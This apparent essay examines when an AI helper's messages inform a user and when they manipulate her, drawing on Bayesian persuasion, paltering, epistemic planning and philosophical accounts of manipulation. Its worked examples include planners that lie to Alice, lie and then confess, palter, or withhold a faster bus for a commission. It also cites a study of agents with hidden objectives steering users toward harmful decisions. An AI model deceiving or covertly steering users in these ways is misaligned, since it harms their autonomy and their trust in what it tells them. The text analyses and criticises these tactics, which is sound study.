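The helper collects 60 payments. Alice averages 40 minutes, the same as she would with no helper. If the helper counted the seats just before her stop, she would average 34 minutes and it would collect 30 payments. Every message is true and sincere, and she knows how the helper makes its count.

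Knowing the method does protect her from anything worse, because a rational listener can't lose on average from information she is free to ignore. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be involved. The hearer in the inform action has no such protection, because she believes whatever she hears. A helper free to lie could send her to the stop every morning, and she would then average 48 minutes.

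The prosecutor's method depends on knowing the judge's prior. If the true prior were 0.2 and he still used 3/7, the outcome g would raise her belief only to 0.37, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior and looks for investigations that are robust to that uncertainty. So a better estimate of Alice's beliefs makes both a well-meaning helper and a paid one more effective.

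### Why a helper with Alice's interests should disclose

The paid helper gains by mixing good mornings with bad ones. A helper that cares only about Alice's minutes has no reason to. If she thinks line 2 has room with probability q, then compared with walking she can expect to save

S(q) = max(0, 20q − 20(1 − q)) = max(0, 40q − 20)

The zero is what she saves by staying away from the stop. S is flat up to q = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex, and spreading her beliefs out towards certainty never lowers her average saving and may raise it. With full disclosure, she is certain of room on 30% of mornings and saves 20 minutes on each, an average of 6 minutes per morning. With the depot count, her q never exceeds 0.5, so she saves nothing.

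Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is optimal for a speaker whose payoff is convex in the listener's beliefs. The payoff is convex whenever the speaker and listener share interests. For any fixed choice of Alice's, the expected payoff is a straight line in q. She picks the choice whose line is highest at her current q, and the maximum of several straight lines is convex. Informally, she can always ignore a fact, so having it can't make her decision worse. The theorem leaves out the time it takes to talk, so a helper still shouldn't spend time on a fact that won't affect what she does.

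A speaker can do best by disclosing everything even when its interests don't perfectly match the listener's. In another of their examples, a lobbyist can pay for a study to influence a politician who wants the best policy. The lobbyist's own ideal is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed favourite. If the best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best by commissioning a fully revealing study, and if it has less than half, by commissioning none, however extreme the favourite is. Closer interests don't always bring more disclosure, though, because a speaker whose listener already leans the speaker's way may need less information to sway her.

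The assumption of a shared prior is harder to grant. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, analyse speakers and listeners who start from different beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks line 2 has room on 60% of mornings, the helper thinks 90%, and the only evidence is a seat sensor that is right 80% of the time. After a reading of "full", the helper still puts the chance of room at 69%, while Alice puts it at 27%. The helper thinks she should go, but she will go only if she doesn't hear the reading. A helper that wants only what is best for her therefore has a motive to withhold it.

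This result is awkward for a helper whose whole job is to correct false beliefs, because the helper is most useful to people who disagree with it. It can show Alice the records behind its 90%, along with the reading, and let her change her own mind.

### True statements that invite false conclusions

So far Alice has known how the helper picks its facts. Usually a listener has to guess, partly from what the speaker didn't mention. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, a speaker shouldn't say what he believes to be false or lacks evidence for. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) adds that if a planned remark may imply something the speaker believes to be false, he should include information that blocks the inference.

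Somebody asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, and most associate professors have tenure, but Sam doesn't. A plain "yes" would be true, but the questioner would probably conclude that Sam has tenure, by a default rule that the case is typical unless somebody says otherwise. The better answer is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

Defaults can also cause trouble later. A new user who has read all his messages asks how to leave a mail program. Pressing the return key is enough in his situation, but in others he has to type QUIT. If the expert mentions only the return key, the user can leave this time but will be stuck when he needs to type QUIT.

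People can also draw false conclusions because of what they expect from experts. A student who is doing badly in a course asks whether she can still drop it. The deadline has passed, so "no" is true. But she expects an expert to mention any alternatives, so she will take a bare "no" to mean there are none. The helpful answer adds that she can take an incomplete and ask for more time.

A planner can follow the revised maxim by testing each remark on its model of the hearer:

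1. Compute what she would believe after the remark, including what she would infer from it.
2. Look for new beliefs that the helper thinks are false.
3. Add a remark that corrects them, and test the longer message in the same way.

In one version of the earlier example, Alice thinks that both bus lines fill up together. If she heard only that line 2 has room, she would conclude that line 1 does too and go to line 1. The helper should therefore add that line 1 is still crowded, which raises the total from 21 to 22 minutes.

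A speaker can't anticipate every conclusion a hearer might draw, so Joshi and colleagues limit the duty to false inferences that the speaker can check against the knowledge already in focus, which is roughly what they had to look up to answer. They concede that they haven't defined this precisely. For a helper that plans, a natural limit would be the facts on which Alice's available plans depend. These would include the crowd on line 1, but not the bus home unless the trip home is part of the problem.

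#### Paltering

Speakers also exploit such inferences on purpose. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define "paltering" as actively making true statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from omission, which is passive. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering is common in negotiations. Time magazine reports that the studies had more than 1,750 participants in total, and that over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. According to their 2014 working paper, it can help negotiators claim more value.

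In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers explained that paltering has the same effect as lying, but that some of the studies suggest it feels less deceptive to the person doing it. These results deserve some caution. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* covers the origin of the paper's data, including whether one co-author, Francesca Gino, helped collect it, and gives the authors a place to explain whether they will retract the paper. The definition of paltering is useful even if the data turn out to be unreliable.

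Alice's helper could palter by telling her, "Line 1 is the quickest way to your work." That is true, but if she assumes the helper wouldn't mention a bus she can't board, she will conclude that line 1 has room. A simple planner won't find this trick, because its inform action adds only the stated belief. A planner that predicts what Alice will infer from a remark can find it, and needs the same prediction to follow the revised maxim. Its constraints determine whether it uses the prediction to palter or to avoid paltering.

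### Constraints on the planner

The next table shows the planner's output when the modeller adds one constraint at a time to the faulty domain, where boarding depends only on Alice's belief. In this domain, the helper can also tell her that a line is crowded.

| Constraint | Plan | Clock minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Say falsely that line 1 has room, ride line 1 | 16 |
| The helper must believe what it says | Say that line 2 has room, ride line 2 | 21 |
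| Each true belief about a bus that Alice holds at the end is worth 3 minutes | Say falsely that line 1 has room, ride line 1, then correct both her beliefs | 18 |
| No new false beliefs at any step | Say that line 2 has room, ride line 2 | 21 |
| A crowded bus costs what it costs Alice | Say that line 2 has room, ride line 2 | 21 |

A sincerity constraint blocks direct lies, however much time they would save, and takes no extra computation. But it also stops the helper from asserting anything it merely thinks likely, so the domain needs a way to communicate probabilities. It also forbids lies that most people would forgive, such as the cover story for a surprise party.

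**Preferences for true beliefs.** Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, keep the goal mandatory and add weighted preferences about what agents believe when the plan ends. A "truth" preference for Alice and a fact p holds if

B_Helper p ∧ B_Helper B_Alice p

The planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal and maximizes the total weight of satisfied preferences. It turns each preference into an action cost so that an ordinary planner can do the search. The constraint covers false beliefs however they arise, including those a plan creates by keeping somebody out of the room.

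Klassen and colleagues tested this on Grapevine and on Corridor, in versions where agents may make false announcements. They generated a preference of weight 1 for every agent and nearly every fact. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Actions with the goal alone | Actions with truth preferences | Preferences satisfied (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 agents | 5 | 6 | 2 (3) |
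| Corridor, 7 agents | 5 | 8 | 5 (7) |
| Grapevine, 4 agents, 2 goals | 4 | 11 | 15 (16) |
| Grapevine, 8 agents, 2 goals | 4 | 19 | 63 (64) |
| Grapevine, 8 agents, 8 goals | 7 | 32 | 60 (64) |

The longest plan grew from 7 actions to 32, but avoiding lies doesn't require that many extra actions. Many of them presumably tell agents things that the goal never required them to know. A modeller can keep plans shorter by attaching preferences only to facts that affect somebody's choices. The planner also had only 30 seconds to search, so some of its plans were not the best available.

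The same program can spread false beliefs just as well as true ones, depending on which preferences the modeller chooses. Klassen and colleagues also ran it with preferences for misconceptions, and in Grapevine with 8 agents and 2 goals it found a 16-action plan that satisfied 51 of those preferences, again out of at most 64.

A planner that uses weights to trade true beliefs against time will lie when the lie saves enough time. In the faulty bus domain, the simple lie leaves Alice wrong about both lines, while the truthful plan leaves her right about both. If these were the only options, the planner would lie whenever the weight on each true belief was less than 2.5 minutes.

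Raising the weight doesn't prevent the lie, because the preferences apply only to the final state. The helper can lie, let Alice ride line 1, and correct both beliefs once she is at work, which the planner counts as 1 + 15 + 2 = 18 minutes. This plan leaves her with the same true beliefs as the truthful plan and takes three minutes less, so lying and then confessing is the best plan at any weight above 1.

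**True belief throughout the plan.** To stop this, the constraint has to cover every step. It can rule out only new false beliefs, since Alice starts with one and no plan would qualify otherwise. The modeller adds a fluent called "misled", which becomes true whenever an action gives somebody a belief the helper thinks is false. No action makes it false again, and the goal requires it to be false.

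This can be too strict. Suppose Mary correctly believes that a medical kit is in room B, and a robot moves it to room A while she is away. Her belief becomes false at that moment. The robot can't sincerely tell her beforehand that the kit is in room A, because it isn't there yet. To avoid making her belief false, the robot would have to bring her along, or the domain would need a way to announce intentions.

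A looser rule requires that a belief be true by the time somebody acts on it. The robot could then move the kit and tell Mary before she sets off. For ride(1), this rule amounts to the precondition room(1) that the modeller deleted at the start. The rule does not rule out lies that put Alice off an option, such as telling her the footpath is closed, because her belief about the bus she boards is true.

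**Penalties for leaving others worse off.** Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, deal with robots that change people's beliefs by accident, because nobody told them not to. In their set-up a robot acts first and a person acts afterwards. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state it leaves behind, h is what the person has observed, and V is her expected return from then on. V depends on both s and h because her actions depend on what she has observed, and their results depend on the actual state.

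In one simulated kitchen test, a robot gets an extra reward for the person's expected return, weighted about four times as heavily as its own. The robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. A robot without the extra reward puts everything back in the nearer cupboard, so a person who comes for the dishes loses 7 points searching, or never finds them if she checks only one cupboard. The robot with the extra reward gives up 4 of its own points to return each item to where she expects it. In another test, it gives up 2 points to take a detour around a "wet floor" sign it would otherwise knock over, which saves her from a fall that would lose her 10 points.

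The researchers hand-crafted the person's possible behaviour, so the tests show that the method can work when the robot already has a good model of her. They also point out that the method has no direct way to penalise a false belief. It counts only the consequences, so a false belief that leaves her no worse off carries no penalty.

The method can even favour keeping Alice ignorant. In the last test, a cupboard holds expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it and falls ill, for a loss of 8 points, so the robot closes the door. That seems harmless in a kitchen, but the same logic could lead a helper to withhold any fact it expects Alice to use badly.

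Klassen and colleagues also describe a version of the reward that gives the robot no credit for leaving the person better off than she was at the start. With this cap, the reward restrains the robot but gives it no reason to inform Alice, so the motive to help has to come from the robot's goal.

The penalty works only if V is calculated from Alice's own costs. A helper that gives a crowded ride the 15-minute cost it has for most people will calculate that its lie helped her. With her actual costs, sending her to line 1 comes to 51 minutes, and the truthful plan has the lower total even without a sincerity rule. Using her costs is also the only one of these constraints that stops the paid helper. That helper's depot counts are sincere and leave her with no false belief, but a helper that minimises her minutes would count the seats at her stop instead.

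This approach requires somebody to find out what Alice minds, and she may not want to explain. Her costs also don't rule out every lie. Suppose she doubts the helper's seat counts, and convincing her with a live picture takes five minutes. Falsely telling her that her sister is on line 2 and sees empty seats takes one minute. She gets to work in 21 minutes with the lie and 25 with the picture, so unless her costs include a dislike of being lied to, the lie has the lower cost. The sincerity rule therefore has to stay in the domain as a precondition even when every cost comes from her.

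## Judging whether informing helped or manipulated

A remark can satisfy every constraint on the planner and still leave Alice feeling used. Suppose the helper tells her that line 2 has room. The helper believes this, the bus does have room, and she gets to work in 21 minutes instead of 40. A month later, she learns that the bus company pays the helper for each passenger it sends. Did the helper inform her or manipulate her?

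The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong. Someone could think the paid helper manipulated Alice but did nothing wrong. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, because calling an act manipulative would then assume the act is wrong instead of giving a reason to think so.

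### Accounts of manipulation

One account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine, but most of what people call manipulation doesn't do this. When the helper lies to Alice about a bus, the lie works only because she reasons from what she heard. Massimo Renzo (2025) argues instead that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. But "reason" has several meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Given what Alice believes, she has every reason to walk, but given the facts, she should take line 2. Whether a truthful helper improves or disturbs her response to her reasons therefore depends on which reasons count.

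Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if she dwells on something that matters little to her choice. This definition covers guilt trips and scare tactics as well as lies, but it doesn't clearly cover pressure. If the helper sends "line 2 has room" 20 times in one morning until Alice gives in, every message is true, and she may have no faulty belief or emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake, so all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. This isn't obviously true of all pressure, since Alice might sensibly decide to take the bus just to stop the messages.

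Philosophers who accept this kind of account also disagree about whose standards apply. Suppose the helper thinks line 1 is crowded but tells Alice that it has room, and the bus is in fact nearly empty. The helper tried to give her a false belief by its own standards, but the belief it gave her is fine by an objective standard.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes an experiment that fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves, although nobody had told them anything false. But most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only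 has to hide his intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about both the nagging and the reason for it.

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, put concealment into a formula. In their definition, a manipulator deliberately uses somebody as a means to an end and makes sure that she doesn't know it. E_A φ means that Alice's actions lead to φ, Eᵈ_H φ means that the helper deliberately brings about φ, and K_A stands for what Alice knows. The basic case is then

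Eᵈ_H (E_A φ ∧ ¬K_A Eᵈ_H E_A φ)

If φ is that Alice takes line 2, the formula means that the helper deliberately gets her to take line 2 and deliberately keeps her from knowing that the helper did so. A related formula covers keeping somebody from doing something. Side effects don't count as deliberate. In their example, a driver who crashes his car for the insurance money and happens to kill somebody has deliberately caused the crash but not the death.

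Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion is nearly the same, except that the victim does know. They explain coercion as influence by pressure, but the formula doesn't mention pressure, so a helper that said "I'm telling you this so that you'll take line 2" would count as coercing Alice. Requiring a coercer to take away the victim's other acceptable options could fix this. A helper that aims only to give Alice a belief, whatever she then does, avoids the problem because they class that as persuasion. The planner in the bus domain aims at more than a belief, since Alice's ride is a step in its plan.

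Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four marks of manipulation instead of a definition:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
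- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

They find problems with all four. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. People can be ignorant of a system in many ways, and it is unclear which of these make its influence covert. Deciding what counts as harm requires a value judgement. A designer can still use the marks as a guide without settling the definition. For example, ending the bus company's payments would remove an incentive to manipulate Alice, whether or not incentives are part of the definition.

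Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This definition covers paltering as well as lying, and it is clearer than the accounts of manipulation. However, it does not cover influence through fear or pressure that creates no false belief.

### Where the accounts part

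On most of these accounts, a person can manipulate someone by telling the truth. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the person is trying to make you more afraid than the risk warrants. It is deception only if they want you to believe something false, such as that your flight is dangerous. A person can also manipulate someone with useful information. On Renzo's account, Alice could be right to take line 2 but do so for a reason the helper made up.

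The accounts disagree more about concealment. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If a person knows that somebody is influencing her, they call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. But Alice might see that the helper is trying to frighten her, wish that it wouldn't, and be frightened anyway. She hasn't agreed to this, though the helper hasn't taken away any of her options, so neither "persuasion" nor "coercion" seems right. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) suggests treating concealment only as a good proxy for manipulation, one that can mislead in particular cases.

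Whether an influence did harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a third line also has room and takes 12 minutes, but Alice thinks it is crowded too. The paid helper mentions only line 2, and she gets to work in 21 minutes. That is 19 minutes faster than if she had heard nothing, but 8 minutes slower than if she had heard about line 3, which would have taken 1 + 12 = 13 minutes. An account of manipulation that requires harm must therefore specify the comparison. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms somebody, because many people object to being manipulated for their own good.

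#### What a planner can intend

Intent is easier to check in a planner than in a language model because a planner has an explicit objective and a model of the world. Carroll and colleagues report Hal Ashton's test for intent, which is based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The planner that chose the lie about line 1 in the last section meets all four conditions for intending Alice's false belief. It could have chosen the truth about line 2, it tracked what Alice believed, it predicted that she would believe the lie, and it saved 5 minutes because she did.

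A modeller can check whether a false belief was a means to the goal or a side effect by deleting it from the action's predicted effects. If the plan then fails, the belief was a means. Alice, for example, can't board without her false belief about line 1. But when a robot moves a medical kit while Mary is away, the plan works whatever she believes, so her false belief is a side effect.

In Michael Klenk's (2022) account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulation doesn't require an intent to mislead. It requires only that the manipulator influence somebody while disregarding whether his method shows her any reasons to do what he wants. A planner with no sincerity rule meets this description, because it compares true and false remarks only by their effects. Language models can behave similarly. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Sabour and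 colleagues found that conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which tactics to use.

### Five questions

A modeller doesn't have to settle the definition before judging a remark. Anne Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on one than to find the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that feature is a problem. The following questions look for such features:

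1. **Does the speaker believe it?** The sincerity precondition checks this.
2. **Does it leave the actor's relevant beliefs more accurate?** The modeller compares her beliefs before and after the remark, including what she would infer from it. The relevant beliefs are those on which her available plans depend.
3. **Is the goal the actor's own?** The costs in the plan should also be hers.
4. **Would it still work if the actor knew why the helper said it?** The modeller adds the helper's reason to her beliefs and plans as she would.
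5. **Would the helper have said it if it had favoured another choice?** The modeller moves any reward the helper gets to a different choice and runs the planner again.

Five versions of the bus case show how the answers differ:

- **Plain truth.** The helper says that line 2 has room, to save Alice time.
- **Truth for a commission.** It says the same thing, but the bus company pays it for each passenger and Alice doesn't know.
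- **Better line unmentioned.** Line 3 also has room and is faster, but the helper is paid for line 2 and mentions only that.
- **Kindly lie.** To get around Alice's doubts about its seat counts, the helper tells her the lie about her sister seeing empty seats on line 2.
- **Frightening truth.** Alice knows that line 2 has room but prefers to walk. A helper that counts clock minutes instead of her own costs tells her that a car hit a pedestrian on her road last month, which is true.

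| Case | 1. Believes it? | 2. More accurate beliefs? | 3. Her own goal? | 4. Works if she knows why? | 5. Said regardless of choice favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth for a commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also the company's | Yes, if she still trusts it or can check | Depends on the size of the payment |
| Better line unmentioned | Yes | About line 2, but not line 3 | Only where it doesn't conflict with the payment | No, she would ask about other lines | No |
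| Kindly lie | No | About the seats, but not her sister | Yes | No | No |
| Frightening truth | Yes | Not if she now overestimates the risk | No, the costs aren't hers | Perhaps, since fear can outlast an explanation | No |

The accounts agree about the plain truth, as long as the helper doesn't hide what it is doing. They disagree about much of the rest:

| Case | Noggle: faulty beliefs or emotions | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Leturc and Bonnet: concealed steering | Deception |
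|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | No | No | No | No |
| Truth for a commission | No, unless her belief that the helper is impartial counts | Yes, if a hidden motive is enough | Only if it hides that it is steering her | Only if it means her to think it is unpaid |
| Better line unmentioned | Yes, if it draws her attention away from line 3 | Yes | Yes, if it deliberately hides that it is keeping her off line 3 | Not if it only leaves her old belief alone |
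| Kindly lie | Yes | Yes | Only if it hides that it is steering her | Yes |
| Frightening truth | Yes, if it aims at more fear than the risk warrants | Not if she can see what it is doing | Not if she can see what it is doing | Only if it means her to overestimate the risk |

Leturc and Bonnet's formula can miss the kindly lie because Alice may know that the helper wants her on line 2, even though she doesn't know it made up the evidence. They have a separate formula for lies. The first formula can miss the hidden commission in the same way, because it requires the helper to hide its steering, not its motive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, which fits the commission better.

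#### How much the payment matters

Suppose the planner counts each payment from the bus company as w minutes saved. To answer the fifth question for the commission case, the modeller pays the helper for Alice's walks instead. Walking then counts as 40 − w minutes in the plan and telling her about line 2 counts as 21 minutes, so the helper still tells her if w is less than 19.

The result changes once line 3 is available. If the payment is again for line 2, the helper counts sending Alice there as 21 − w minutes and sending her to line 3 as 13, so it keeps quiet about line 3 if w is more than 8. A payment that counts for 10 minutes therefore makes no difference when line 2 is the best bus, but makes Alice's trip 8 minutes longer when line 3 is. She can't tell from the remark which situation she is in, so a paid helper should disclose the payment even on mornings when it has no effect.

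Disclosure also lets the helper observe the answer to the fourth question instead of predicting it. If telling Alice about the payment takes another minute and she still takes line 2, she gets to work in 22 minutes and has chosen knowing about the helper's interest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies a related idea, an interface that discloses manipulation to users during a conversation. It measures the effect of manipulation by how far users' beliefs shift. That measure suits an experiment in which the researchers have made the agent manipulative, but it couldn't distinguish manipulation from informing in Alice's case, because the plain truth also changes her belief about line 2 completely.

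#### Pressure and framing

The second question catches nagging, which the fourth misses because nagging can work even when the person knows exactly what the nagger wants. If the helper tells Alice 20 times that line 2 has room, the first message makes her beliefs more accurate and the other 19 add nothing, so if she changes her mind after the last one, the helper has worn her down rather than informed her.

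Wording is harder to judge. The helper could say that 70% of the seats are free or that 30% are taken, and the first might sound more inviting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar choice for surgeons. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Some people defend such framing because a surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The entry responds with an analogy in which a man on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. If the helper always reports seats the same way, whichever bus it would like Alice to take, it avoids choosing words to sway her.

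### May the helper work on Alice's fear?

Helping Alice could mean changing her beliefs about buses or removing her fear of crowds. Without that fear, she could take line 1 and get to work in 15 minutes. A helper that tried to remove it without asking her would be acting paternalistically, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two kinds of objection that apply to manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion alike. The Kantian objection is that these practices insult a person's dignity and fail to respect her autonomy. The welfarist objection is that they replace her choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about her life than she does. In Alice's case, the welfarist objection supports the limit already set for model reconciliation, under which the helper may correct her beliefs about buses but should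 leave alone her abilities and preferences, including her fear of crowds.

Changing Alice's feelings also makes it harder to measure whether the helper did any good. In the frightening-truth case, walking feels like 40 minutes to her and the bus like 45. Suppose that after hearing about the accident she dreads the road so much that the walk feels like 60. Hearing the remark and taking the bus feels like 46 minutes, which is 14 minutes better than walking by her new feelings but 6 minutes worse by her old ones. A planner that could change her feelings and then evaluate its plans by the changed ones could make almost any plan look helpful. The modeller should therefore use her feelings from before the helper spoke, unless she asks for help in changing them.

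Some of her fear may depend on false beliefs. She might think the driver won't let her off between stops when he will. The helper can correct this like any other belief about buses, as long as it is also willing to tell her when a driver won't let her off. If the road she walks along is icy, the helper should tell her that too, even though it may alarm her, because her alarm would fit the risk.

On Noggle's account, soothing Alice needn't be manipulation if her fear is out of proportion, because calming it brings the emotion closer to its ideal. Shlomo Cohen does count it as manipulation when people quell somebody's insecurities by non-rational means to make social life easier, but he thinks this is often harmless. According to the publisher's description of his book-length theory (Cohen 2025), manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. Noggle and Cohen could therefore agree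 that the helper may speak gently to Alice but disagree about whether doing so is manipulation.

Alice can also ask the helper to influence her. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Alice might decide, with her therapist, to practise on half-full buses and ask the helper to encourage her. If she wants to back out that morning, reminding her of her decision is an honest way to help. Making her feel guilty might work too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that manipulating somebody into keeping her own resolution can still be wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act even if other reasons outweigh it, so the helper should look for a better way first.

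The time to get Alice's consent is beforehand, when she is calm. Carroll and colleagues mention that one could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. But if the influence changed Alice's values, it may also have caused her approval.

### Whether people approve of lying

Shvo and McIlraith require an assistive agent to be benevolent and forbid it to deceive or manipulate for its own interests. These requirements don't settle whether the agent may lie for Alice's benefit. They cite a study whose participants were generally positive about an AI agent lying for the "greater good", and call for further work on such questions, including cases where people want to harm themselves.

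The study is by Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*. They asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a two-member team searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group of 49 judged how they might mislead a human teammate. Another group of 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and a third group of 48 judged how they might mislead a robot. Each group considered three tactics:

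- **Belief shaping:** falsely reporting that an area has been searched, so that the teammate goes elsewhere.
- **A white lie:** explaining a roundabout route by falsely saying that one door is blocked, which is quicker than listing all the rubble.
- **Blocking a path:** forcing the teammate to take a longer route and unlock a door that the other team member needs to get through.

Participants rated statements on a five-point scale, including one that it is fine to give the untrue information "since it achieves greater teaming performance". They then rated the same tactic again, assuming the teammate would probably find out.

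Participants in all three groups were divided over belief shaping, and hearing that the teammate would find out changed their responses little. The white lie was more popular, with about 60% approving when the teammate was a robot. Once participants heard that the teammate would find out, only the group misleading a robot still responded positively. About 60% also approved of blocking the path when a robot had to take the longer route, but responses were mixed when a participant did it to a human. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati called that 60% "significantly positive". They changed this to "relatively more positive" in the 2019 version, and neither version reports a statistical test.

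Participants were more comfortable with a true explanation that the speaker hadn't used in planning the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it, and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, but with around 50 people per group, that is only about five people.

"Generally positive" is therefore a generous summary for a helper like Alice's. The relevant group is the 50 people who judged a robot misleading a human. Across all the scenarios, their answers were divided, and almost identical to the answers about humans misleading humans. Approval rose most clearly when the victim was a robot. The statement about blocking the path also referred to "untrue information", although blocking a path doesn't involve telling anybody anything, so it is unclear what people were approving.

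#### Why approval doesn't settle it

Participants imagined misleading a teammate or judged a robot that did so. None of them was the one being misled, and someone who expects to be misled may judge it differently. Even a large majority couldn't consent on Alice's behalf. In cases where approval disappeared if the victim would find out, people approved of the lie only if it stayed secret, which is a warning sign under the fourth question.

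The statements also assumed that the lie would work. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sets the moral issues aside and asks how an agent could ever guarantee this. If the searcher who falsely reported an area as clear never reaches it, nobody will look there, and somebody may be trapped inside. The book adds that people may judge a machine much more harshly for lying than for making an honest mistake.

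Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, approach permissibility through trust instead of counting votes. Alice's trust matters in the kindly-lie case because the helper makes up a report from her sister to get around her doubts about the helper's seat counts.

None of this shows that a kind lie is always wrong. Sunstein's mother told his father that he was basically fine, after doctors had found a brain tumour and given him about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. But her lie could spare his father a year of dread, while the helper's lie saves Alice only four minutes, getting her to work in 21 minutes instead of the 25 it would have taken with the live picture.

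Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such lies with those of doctors, who long considered it acceptable to keep bad news from patients. Support for this has fallen considerably among doctors and patients. In a 2004 case, a surgeon was held liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also cite the philosopher Sissela Bok on the "cumulative harm" of placebos, which depend on patients' trust and stop working as that trust fades.

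Alice deals with her helper every morning, so the same problem arises. Suppose that if she discovered the lie, she would ignore the helper, even its live pictures, for five mornings. She would walk for 40 minutes each time instead of getting to work in 25, and lose 75 minutes in all. The lie saves only 4 minutes, so she loses time on average if the chance of discovery is above about 5%. Her sister could reveal the lie just by mentioning that she wasn't on the bus.
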